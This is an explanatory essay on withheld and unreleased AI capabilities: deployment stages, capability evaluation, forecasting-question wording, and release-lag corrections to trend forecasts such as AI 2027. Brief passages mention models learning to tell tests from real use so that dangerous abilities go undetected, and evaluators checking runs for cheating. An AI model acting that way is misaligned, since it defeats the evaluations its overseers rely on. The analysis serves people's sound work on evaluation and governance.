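# How forecasts and governance treat withheld or unreleased AI capabilities

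## How a capability can exist without being released or used

AI companies routinely have models that the public cannot use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others train a model, test it, use it internally and then, weeks or months later, offer it to customers. Some models never reach customers, and others are released with certain abilities blocked. The internal frontier is the highest capability that exists inside any developer at a given time, while the public frontier is the highest capability in general release, meaning available to any ordinary customer or user.

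It is hard to know how large the gap is between the AI capabilities that exist and those that have been released or used, but the gap matters for forecasting, economics and law. A forecaster who predicts that AI will do some task by 2028 has to decide whether a private demonstration counts. An economist who studies jobs cares about what firms do with the models they can buy. A law that imposes safety duties only at the moment of sale doesn't cover anything that happened before it.

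A capability here means what a system can do when someone prompts it competently and gives it tools and enough computing time, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A capability reaches everyday use through six stages: training, elicitation and testing, internal deployment, restricted access, general release and adoption.

### The stages, and who can see them

Developers train a model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the developer runs vast amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such data well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but few useful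 behaviours. In post-training, the developer shows the model worked examples and rewards good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, alternating between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results.

A model "finished" in January and the model that customers get in August may therefore share a name but differ a lot in ability. "Finished" can mean that pretraining has ended, and the same assessment attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. Dating a capability from the end of pretraining will tend to date it too early. Developers also hold the evidence that a training run has ended, so outsiders mostly have to rely on remarks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic employee who told a journalist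 that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", half a year before ChatGPT came out. The claim may well be true, but it rests on one person's statement.

To find out what a newly trained model can do, people have to draw out its abilities through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. Researchers call this elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the non-profit evaluator publishes its measurements, describes how METR does this. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all, and check whether it cheated or ran out of its computing allowance. The process takes at least a week or two.

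Passing such a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a better scaffold or a longer run might have worked. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Scores can also overstate ability, because some models have seen the test questions in training and because tidy test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard.

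Only the developer's staff and the outside testers it invites see these results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and marks whether each was done in partnership with the developer, as with GPT-4.5, or without company involvement, as with DeepSeek-R1. Evaluators can work without the company's help only after a model is released.

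According to Stix and colleagues, internal deployment begins when a developer makes a system available for use only within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it in nearly the same words but also require the system to be functioning and performing tasks, so they would probably not count a prototype that researchers are still experimenting with.

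Sources disagree more sharply about the word "only". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately drop it. They count any model that staff use for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Their reason is sound, because a model on public sale can still do damage if it has access to the company's training code. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses similarly loose wording. But the narrower definition is the right one for measuring how far internal capabilities are ahead of public ones, and it excludes less than it seems to. It applies to systems, and a system includes the prompts and databases around the weights. A company that sells a guarded version of a model and gives its engineers an unguarded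 one is running two systems on almost the same weights, and one of them is purely internal.

The internal and public versions of a model can differ a great deal. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with added filters, while staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, and that employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions. Outsiders have mostly had to guess how common these practices are. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence on what permissions internal systems have, and they presented their own account as partly speculative.

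The evidence of internal deployment consists of usage logs, access lists and the experience of employees. Even inside the company, only a few teams or only the leadership may have access. An internal system produces none of the user reports, press coverage and independent analysis that a product on the market does, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist. The best outside look so far came in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. All four stayed, but the arrangement depended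 on their goodwill.

This stage can last from weeks to more than a year. Stix and colleagues put it at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and more than a year for the company's speech tool, Voice Engine. More recently, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was used internally for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

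Under restricted access, selected outside organisations or people can use the system, but the public cannot. Evidence of what the model can do starts to reach people outside the developer, because these partners see how it performs on their own work and may talk about it. Strictly, giving an invited evaluator an account already counts as restricted access, even though nobody is yet using the model for ordinary work.

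General release is the easiest stage to verify because anyone can sign up and try the model. But users can test only the released version, which has safeguards and limits on computing time. If it refuses a task, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without the safeguards.

Adoption means regular use for a real task, so access alone does not show that a capability has been adopted. Developers have usage logs and firms know their own practice, but everyone else relies on surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI by early 2026 at almost a billion. That figure does not show which tasks people trust it with, and at work the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for can be wide.

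### Out of order, and several at once

The order above is typical, but not every system follows it. Staff may start using a model before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities, which is why METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, called for such tests before widespread internal use. Testing can also come after release, as when METR evaluates a public model on its own initiative. Some systems skip stages. Meta used TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests, on Instagram and Facebook without offering it to anyone else, so the tool went from internal deployment to adoption without being released. A company can also reverse a release by switching off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model because users have already downloaded the weights.

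A model can be at several stages at once. Engineers may use an unrestricted version for research while customers use one with safeguards. Both versions may also have an ability that nobody has elicited, because nobody has thought to try the task or to let the model work on it for ten hours. That ability would still exist under the definition given earlier, so any statement about the internal frontier, even the developer's, is a lower bound.

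### Three ways of measuring capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic checks. It separates stronger models from weaker ones until the best models solve nearly all of the tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score, and success on harder benchmarks raises the score more. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

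METR's time horizon for an AI agent is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which are mostly in software, not how long the agent can run unattended.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By May 2026 METR was also warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In November it introduced far longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

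Published trend lines mostly track the public frontier, which limits what they can show about withheld capabilities. METR's horizon page covers public models, as does its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and if outsiders cannot run the model, those results have to come from the developer or someone the developer has given access.

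### Reasons for withholding, and what silence means

If no product on sale can do a certain task and no company has announced a model that can, what we can infer about companies' most capable internal models depends on why a company would withhold one that could do the task.

A capability most often goes unreleased because its developer is still testing it. Maheshwari and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal evaluation and revision before a possible release, and every leading model goes through a similar process. A short silence is therefore expected whether or not the capability exists. It is sensible to assume by default that developers have something somewhat better than what they sell.

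Fear of misuse leads companies to withhold particular abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing pathogens, so the public frontier will understate AI most in the areas where an understatement is most dangerous. A company can restrict these abilities and still release the model. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A lack of public demonstrations in these fields is therefore poor evidence that the ability is missing. METR made a related point, also in 2025, that people who know what unrestricted image generators can produce will distrust a suspicious photograph, so they are harder to fool than people who do not know.

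Misalignment means that a system's goals differ from what its developers intended. Because this concern applies to the whole model, a company might withhold even the model's harmless abilities. An outsider who sees no progress in legal drafting, for example, could be seeing a side effect of a safety problem unrelated to law. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe such fears in November 2026. These fears suggest that strong unreleased models exist, but they don't show how much those models can do.

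Computing cost can keep a capability out of products, but it gives a company no motive for secrecy. A model can perform well above its everyday level when given more computing time per problem, and a company may want to publicise such a result even if it could not afford to offer it to millions of customers. The capability would then appear in the company's announcements but not in its product list. If the company has not announced it either, cost alone is a poor explanation for the secrecy.

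A company has a commercial reason to hide even the existence of a model. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could be worth more inside the company than on the market, and that selling it would help rivals catch up. If so, outsiders can infer almost nothing from a company's silence about AI research ability in particular. This was a prediction, though, and they called their evidence limited. Developers have kept releasing models since. METR added measurements of at least six more public models between February and April 2026, and by May had yet to measure three others. Companies also need revenue and like to impress investors, which are both reasons to disclose. But a company could release models steadily and still keep back a stronger one each time.

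When a government orders a company to withhold a model, the company no longer decides when to release it. If the order is public, outsiders learn that the model exists and that officials think it matters, so its later absence from the market is no evidence that the capability doesn't exist. If the order is secret, outsiders would be unable to tell it from a company's decision to stay quiet for commercial reasons.

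### An invented example

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has a model called Tern. The task is to rewrite old banking programs in a modern programming language so that they pass the bank's own tests. Tern counts as able to do this if it succeeds with at least eight programs in ten.

| Date | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Pretraining ends | 0 in 10 |
| 2 March | Post-training ends, but nobody tries the task | Unknown |
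| 20 March | Testers add tools and allow hours of computing time per program | 8 in 10 |
| 1 April | Larkfield's engineers start using Tern, without safeguards | 8 in 10 |
| 15 May | Five banks get access under contract | 8 in 10 |
| 1 September | General release, with a cap on computing time | 4 in 10 |
| 1 December | Larkfield sells an uncapped version at a higher price | 8 in 10 |
| The following June | Half of all large banks use Tern routinely for this work | 8 in 10 |

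On 10 March, AI can already do this task, because the model that will pass the test exists, but no one is in a position to say so. On 1 June, a Larkfield engineer and a programmer at one of the five banks would both say that AI can do it, while a journalist who had tried every product on sale would say that it can't. A customer who tests Tern in October and reports four successes in ten describes the product correctly but understates the model's ability. By January, anyone can buy the full ability, but an economist who surveys the banks would still find most of them doing the job by hand.

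The release lag is the time from when a capability first exists inside a developer to its general release. Here it is nine months, from 2 March to 1 December. It would be nearly eleven months if measured from the end of pretraining. Measuring from 2 March to 1 September, when Tern first goes on sale, gives six months, but the version sold then fails the test.

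## Forecasting questions: feasible, publicly announced or in use

In the invented example, Tern could rewrite old banking programs from March, so a prediction that AI would be able to do this by the end of June would have been right. A prediction that an AI with this ability would be on sale by then would have missed by five months. To judge a prediction that the ability would be publicly announced by then, a reader would need to know whether Larkfield or one of its five banks had told the public. Real forecasting questions also cover different stages, so their dates are hard to compare unless the reader knows which stage each one is about.

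### AI Impacts: feasibility

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports responses from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, would be feasible. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to. Two broader questions, one about all tasks and one about all occupations, included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

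If a question asks when a task will be feasible, secret systems count, and so do systems that could be built but haven't been. For example, folding laundry is already feasible if a lab could make a robot to do it within a year but chooses to spend its money elsewhere. Only the best-resourced labs could check such a claim, and even their engineers would be guessing about a project they had not tried. If a lab never discloses what it can do, outsiders learn only that the task had become feasible by the time someone did it in public. This would be a serious problem in a contest with prizes, but it does little harm in a survey that collects beliefs and never scores them.

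### Metaculus: publicly announced

Matthew Barnett (2020) opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. It has become one of the best-known forecasting questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), with about 1,900 forecasters. The full terms also appear in a mirror of the question on another site, Manifold. To qualify, a single system has to withstand two hours of conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car when given robot hardware, and do very well on two benchmarks, one of expert knowledge and one of programming.

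A demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote of a committee consisting of Barnett and two AI experts can settle the question. A model that no outsider can use therefore counts once its developer has described it convincingly. The official date is the first day on which the system and its capabilities have been "publicly described" in a talk, paper, press release or similar source. The rule does not require the description to come from the developer, so a detailed leak could probably set the date if the committee later accepted the system.

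The dating rule is partly retroactive. If a company describes its model in March and the committee votes in October, the answer is March. Any months the model was secret before March don't count. If the developer never discloses the model and nobody leaks it, the question stays open until another system qualifies.

The forecast moved from October 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in mid-March 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, and to 15 April 2030 by late 2026. The terms have also changed slightly. Manifold's version requires at least 75% on every subject in the knowledge benchmark as well as a 90% average, while the March 2026 copy requires only the average.

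### The Forecasting Research Institute: publicly known of, or on sale

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-range questions. One question was when a system meeting four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of" (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The criteria resemble those on Metaculus, except that one involves an old Atari game instead of the model car.

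A forecasting question that uses the wording "known of" does not require an announcement. While a system stays secret, it does not count, and the outcome looks the same as if the system did not exist. A leak or a court filing could make it count against the developer's wishes. The wording is weak because it leaves unclear how firm the public's knowledge has to be, so a newspaper story with anonymous sources might satisfy one judge and not another.

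Another question in the same tournament avoided arguments about evidence by naming the philosopher Nick Bostrom as judge, though he can only affirm the existence of an AGI he has heard about. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent question, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a "commercially available" system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute's standing panel considered the question and will also judge the outcome; more than half of its members have to agree that AGI exists. A system that is secret, or announced but not sold, doesn't count. The definition leaves open whether a model sold only to selected companies would count.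 Customers could help to verify an ordinary product, so this is the easiest of the wordings to check, but it is also the slowest to register a new ability.

None of these questions requires adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), places adoption at a separate stage, when widely used products or workflows include the capability. A question about use has to name the users, because a developer's engineers may rely daily on a system that nobody else has heard of. Outside surveys would miss that use unless the developer reported it.

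| Question | What has to happen | Central forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | Feasible | 2047 | October 2023 (history) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Feasible | 2116 | October 2023 (history) |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Publicly known of | 2060 | October 2022 (history) |
| Tournament, experts | Publicly known of | 2046 | October 2022 (history) |
| Institute's panel, experts | Commercially available | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
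| Institute's panel, superforecasters | Commercially available | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Publicly described | April 2030 | Late 2026 |

The tournament's forecasters last updated their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, so their dates are useful mainly as a record of opinion at the time. Both groups on the 2026 panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel.

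The difference between two rows is not a release lag, because the rows cover different abilities and the forecasts come from different people. Nobody expects a product to first go on sale two decades after the press release that resolves the Metaculus question. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites have to choose concrete tests, which are easier to meet than broader ideas of AGI, and that this probably makes their dates earlier. Public wording can therefore make a forecast later, because disclosure takes time, or earlier, because a checkable test stands in for something harder.

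### From existence to announcement

With the ability held fixed, the effect of disclosure is simple to calculate. Take each date u up to the deadline t. Multiply the probability that the system first exists at u by the probability that disclosure takes no longer than the time remaining, and add up the results:

P(announced by t) = Σ P(first exists at u) × P(disclosure takes at most t − u), summed over all u ≤ t

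Suppose the system has a 20% chance of first existing in each of three quarters. Its developer has a 50% chance of disclosing it in the same quarter, a 30% chance of disclosing it one quarter later, and a 20% chance of saying nothing within the year.

| System first exists in | Probability | Disclosed by the end of the third quarter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
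| Second quarter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Total | 60% | | 42% |

Two forecasters who agree about the technology could thus answer 60% and 42%. Of the 18-point difference, 6 points come from systems that appear in the third quarter and become public in the fourth, and 12 come from systems that stay secret for longer.

By the same numbers, if the third quarter ends without an announcement, the probability that the system exists anyway is 18 divided by 58, or about 31%. The forecaster should therefore roughly halve the original 60%, which still leaves a substantial chance.

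The calculation uses the same disclosure probabilities for every quarter. If developers become more secretive as their models become more valuable, each starting date needs its own set. The probabilities also have to cover disclosure by anyone, because a rival that reaches the same ability and publishes first would end the wait. In a close race, the delay may therefore be shorter than any one company's habits suggest. The calculation also leaves out false claims, even though one could be counted under a rule that accepts a developer's word.

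This matters more when the deadline is close. A six-month delay is small compared with the range in an earlier 2026 copy of the Metaculus forecast, which ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In the nine-month example, however, requiring disclosure lowers the probability by nearly a third.

In the Institute's 2026 survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, panellists forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The published record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public all lay between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic's staff were already using that model before the panellists received the question, so much of the progress the panellists expected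 by the end of the year had already happened inside one company.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expected full automation of labour much later than machines that can do every task, a gap that could be mistaken for a measure of the delay between ability and use. Researchers gave even odds that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047, and that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents to the earlier 2016 survey also put full automation far later than machines doing every task, at 122 years away.

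Taken literally, the answers are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task ought to be better at every job. If anything, "could be built" in the occupation question is a looser condition than "can accomplish" in the task question. But no respondent had to confront the contradiction, because AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations.

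Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest several explanations for why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for machines doing every task, including framing. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about the jobs hardest to automate may push the answer later, whereas "every task" is abstract enough for respondents to overlook them. Framing had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away when researchers named the year in which a given probability would be reached, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

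The forecasts may also differ because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap. The forecast for tasks rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is probably near 30% in 2037, when the forecast for occupations is only 10%. Expected disruption would explain that difference only if respondents thought a disruption had about a two-in-three chance of blocking automation by 2037.

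Another possible explanation is that people consider physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. However, when respondents named jobs likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group was computer and mathematical work, followed by science, which suggests that this is not the main cause.

The remaining explanation is the one that matters most here: some respondents may have ignored the instruction and dated adoption. Grace and colleagues thought this possible from their experience of testing the questions. It is an easy slip to make. Sarma and colleagues, who separate capability from deployment with some care, themselves describe the occupation question as one that requires "economic deployment", contrary to its wording. (Large language models drafted most of that report, with human researchers checking it.)

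If adoption explained the whole gap, researchers would be expecting a delay of about 70 years. That would be longer than the delay for electricity, which raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began adopting it, according to Sarma and colleagues. Researchers may well expect some delay, but framing probably explains more of the gap. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), drops the adoption explanation and says, "We do not know what accounts for this gap".

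In the journal version, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. Projecting those rates forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This suggests that the earlier date better reflects what respondents believed, although progress in one area is narrower than progress on every human task.

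A cleaner experiment would randomly assign respondents to one of two versions of the occupation question, one about machines that could be built and one about machines in regular use. If the answers matched, respondents were probably thinking of adoption even when asked about feasibility. Anyone who quotes 2047 alone is reporting only the more dramatic half of the results. In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts acknowledged that leaving the occupation answers out of its own headline forecast was biased.

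### Public wording or existence wording?

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting methods, puts "Managing Rigor-Relevance Trade-offs" first among its ten challenges. Secret capabilities are a clear example of this trade-off.

Wording a question around public information makes it easier to settle. Forecasters can't be scored until the outcome is settled, and without scores it is hard to know whose probabilities to trust. Taken to the extreme, however, this approach produces questions like Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which resolved No. Anyone could check the answer, but it would have been No even if a lab had developed AGI and kept quiet, and an unfounded claim could have made it Yes.

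Public wording also lets the developer control the date. Its employees may know when the announcement is coming, and the company can bring it forward or delay it. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may try to move forecasts for their own purposes, and the risk is greater when those people can also influence the outcome.

Forecasting questions about whether a capability exists track the danger more closely than questions about whether it has been announced or is in use. Thieves can steal an unannounced model, and a system able to do a company's programming could speed up the company's research before outsiders know of it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want capability developments to guide safety measures, while policy on jobs can wait for visible economic effects.

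Questions that ask whether a capability exists can be resolved in many cases, despite the usual complaint that they can't, because companies often reveal later what they had, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A question can stop taking forecasts in 2028 and resolve in 2030, which leaves time for evidence to come out. The drawbacks are the long wait and a bias toward No, since the question will resolve No if a qualifying system exists but is still secret in 2030. Data on past disclosure delays are biased in a similar way, because they include only the systems that were eventually disclosed.

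For safety decisions, it is better to ask whether a capability exists and to settle the question late, particularly if an outside evaluator with access to internal models can report on them. For ranking forecasters, it is better to ask whether the capability has been publicly announced. An organiser who has room for two questions should ask both about the same capability, because the difference between the answers shows how much secrecy the forecasters expect.

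### A checklist for writing a question

- The ability. Name the tasks, the success rate and the limits on cost, computing time and human help. Even a short gloss can change the target: the Institute's 2026 definition requires a system to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote to the same article describes it as beating top human performance. A question about an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad needs to say whether contest time limits apply.
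- The stage. Choose between feasible, existing, in internal use, available to selected customers, on general sale and in regular use. For "in use", add by whom and how widely.
- The evidence accepted. Decide whether a developer's statement is enough, or whether there must be a demonstration, an outside evaluator's report or a test that any customer can repeat. Say what happens with leaks.
- The judge. Name a person or panel, give them access to confidential evidence if the stage requires it, and fix the text they will apply.
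- Later disclosure. State whether evidence that emerges after the deadline counts, until when, and whether the official date is that of the event or of its publication.

For the banking task, a question built this way might read: "By 30 June 2028, will any AI system, released or not, have rewritten at least 80 of these 100 programs so that they pass the banks' tests, using at most ten hours of computing time per program? A panel of three named engineers will decide from test logs or an outside evaluator's report. Evidence published by 30 June 2030 counts if the test was run by 30 June 2028."

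## AI 2027 and the correction of trends for release delays

Forecasters who extend a trend line also have to decide whether they are predicting when a capability will first exist inside a company or when it will be released. Published trend lines mostly follow public models and plot each one at its release date, so predicting when a capability will first exist requires correcting for the release lag. It is easy to make this correction in the wrong direction, as two forecasters did in a widely read 2025 work.

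In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI becomes superhuman within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written to support the scenario, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for such a system.

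### The argument from a shrinking gap

The forecast depended heavily on whether growth was exponential or faster. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes, at 80% success, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If growth is exponential, the horizon doubles ten times in 45 months and reaches 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. In their faster-than-exponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65). Infinitely many such doublings would take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Both calculations leave out any help that AI gives to AI research. Lifland gave faster-than-exponential growth a 45% probability, and Jurkovic gave it 40%.

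AI 2027 gives two main reasons for expecting the length of tasks AI can complete to double faster over time. METR found that this length doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, although the later figure rested on few models. AI 2027 also suggests that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

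They added a third reason in a footnote, which is still in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the forecast on the Alignment Forum. The "public vs. internal gap has seemed to decrease over time", they wrote. According to rumour, OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining ended, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 3 after only one month. They argued that accounting for this would tilt the trend further towards faster-than-exponential growth.

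In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, replied that correcting for release delays would make the trend less steep rather than steeper. If companies used to hold models back for longer, the early models existed well before their dates on the chart, while recent ones existed only shortly before. Moving each model back to its true date would then spread the points over a longer period and flatten the slope. Part of the recent speed-up might come from companies releasing their models sooner.

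This was right, and Lifland and Jurkovic removed the argument from their page. The AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), concedes that the footnote was flawed but defends faster-than-exponential growth on other grounds, and adds that the forecast should have given such growth more than 45%. One ground is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such an AI is possible, that is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect the bend at horizons of hours or days. Lifland guessed that the bend would become substantial at horizons of between weeks and months.

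Removing the footnote does not seem to have changed the forecast much. The only direct fix the group attributed to titotal's critique was for an unrelated bug in how the model handled AI's contribution to research, and it moved the median date by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median on this method from August 2027 to November 2029.

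The shape of the curve still mattered in the group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to a purely exponential trend moved the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. By mid-2026 the group was giving most weight to a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is less sensitive to the shape of the curve.

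### Deriving the correction

Suppose that a capability first exists inside a developer at time t, and that the developer releases it after a lag of L(t). The release date is then

T = t + L(t)

Let L′ be the change in the lag per unit of internal time. While internal time moves forward by one month, release dates move forward by 1 + L′ months. Progress that takes one doubling time inside the company is therefore spread over a public period that is longer or shorter by the same factor:

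public doubling time = true doubling time × (1 + L′)

In this example, capability has a true doubling time of 6 months, so it doubles four times in 24 months of internal time. The table tracks the model that exists at month 0 and the one at month 24.

| Release lag | First model released | Last model released | Public time for four doublings | Public doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 months | Month 4 | Month 28 | 24 months | 6 months |
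| Falls from 7 months to 1 | Month 7 | Month 25 | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| Grows from 1 month to 7 | Month 1 | Month 31 | 30 months | 7.5 months |

A constant release lag shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope. Lifland and Jurkovic handled this case correctly elsewhere in the same forecast. They projected when public models would reach the required level, then subtracted 1.2 months (with an 80% range from about a week to six months) to estimate when the company would reach it internally.

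Outsiders see release dates, so to find the true doubling time they need to multiply the public doubling time by the internal time elapsed and divide by the public time elapsed. In the second row of the table, this gives 4.5 × 24 / 18 = 6 months.

If the release lag falls at a steady rate, the public trend is steeper on a logarithmic scale but still straight, so it looks exponential. It appears to accelerate only if the lag was steady at first and then began to fall, or if the lag falls faster and faster. The lag must eventually stop falling, because no company can release a model before it exists. The public doubling time in this example then goes back from 4.5 months to 6, and outsiders may think that progress has slowed even though the pace inside the company has not changed.

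The same arithmetic limits how much of METR's speed-up a shrinking release lag could explain. To turn a true doubling time of 7 months into a public one of 3.5, the lag would have to fall by half a month for every month of internal time. Starting at GPT-4's seven months, it would reach zero after 14 months of internal time, or seven months of public time, and the faster trend had already lasted longer than that. If the lag's whole fall from seven months to one instead happened between January 2024 and February 2025, which is a generous assumption, those 14 public months would contain 20 months of internal progress. The true doubling time would then be 5 months, which is slower than the public 3.5 months but still much faster than the old trend.

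So something else must have sped up as well. Kokotajlo leaned towards an explanation unrelated to release dates, namely that from 2024 companies rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that they will not be able to keep increasing it at that rate.

### The lags that are known

Few companies publish the dates needed for this correction. The figures below come from official documents, remarks and rumour, and do not all measure the same thing.

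| Model | Start point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 (stage unclear) | Release, June 2024, or update, October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o1 | First reports of the project, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Grok 3 | End of pretraining, about January 2025 | Release, February 2025 | About 1 month |
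| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | About 3.5 months |

The entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that the model was trained nine to twelve months earlier. He didn't specify whether he meant pretraining or the original version of the model, which is why the range is so wide. The ten-month estimate for o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, starts from press reports about a secret project called Q*. The project must have begun before those reports, but the finished model's abilities may have come later, so the estimate could be too short or too long.

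The last row has the firmest dates. Anthropic gives the first in its system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the second. But the row covers two different models, Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which belong to the same class. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, so the lag had not ended in June for the abilities those safeguards restrict.

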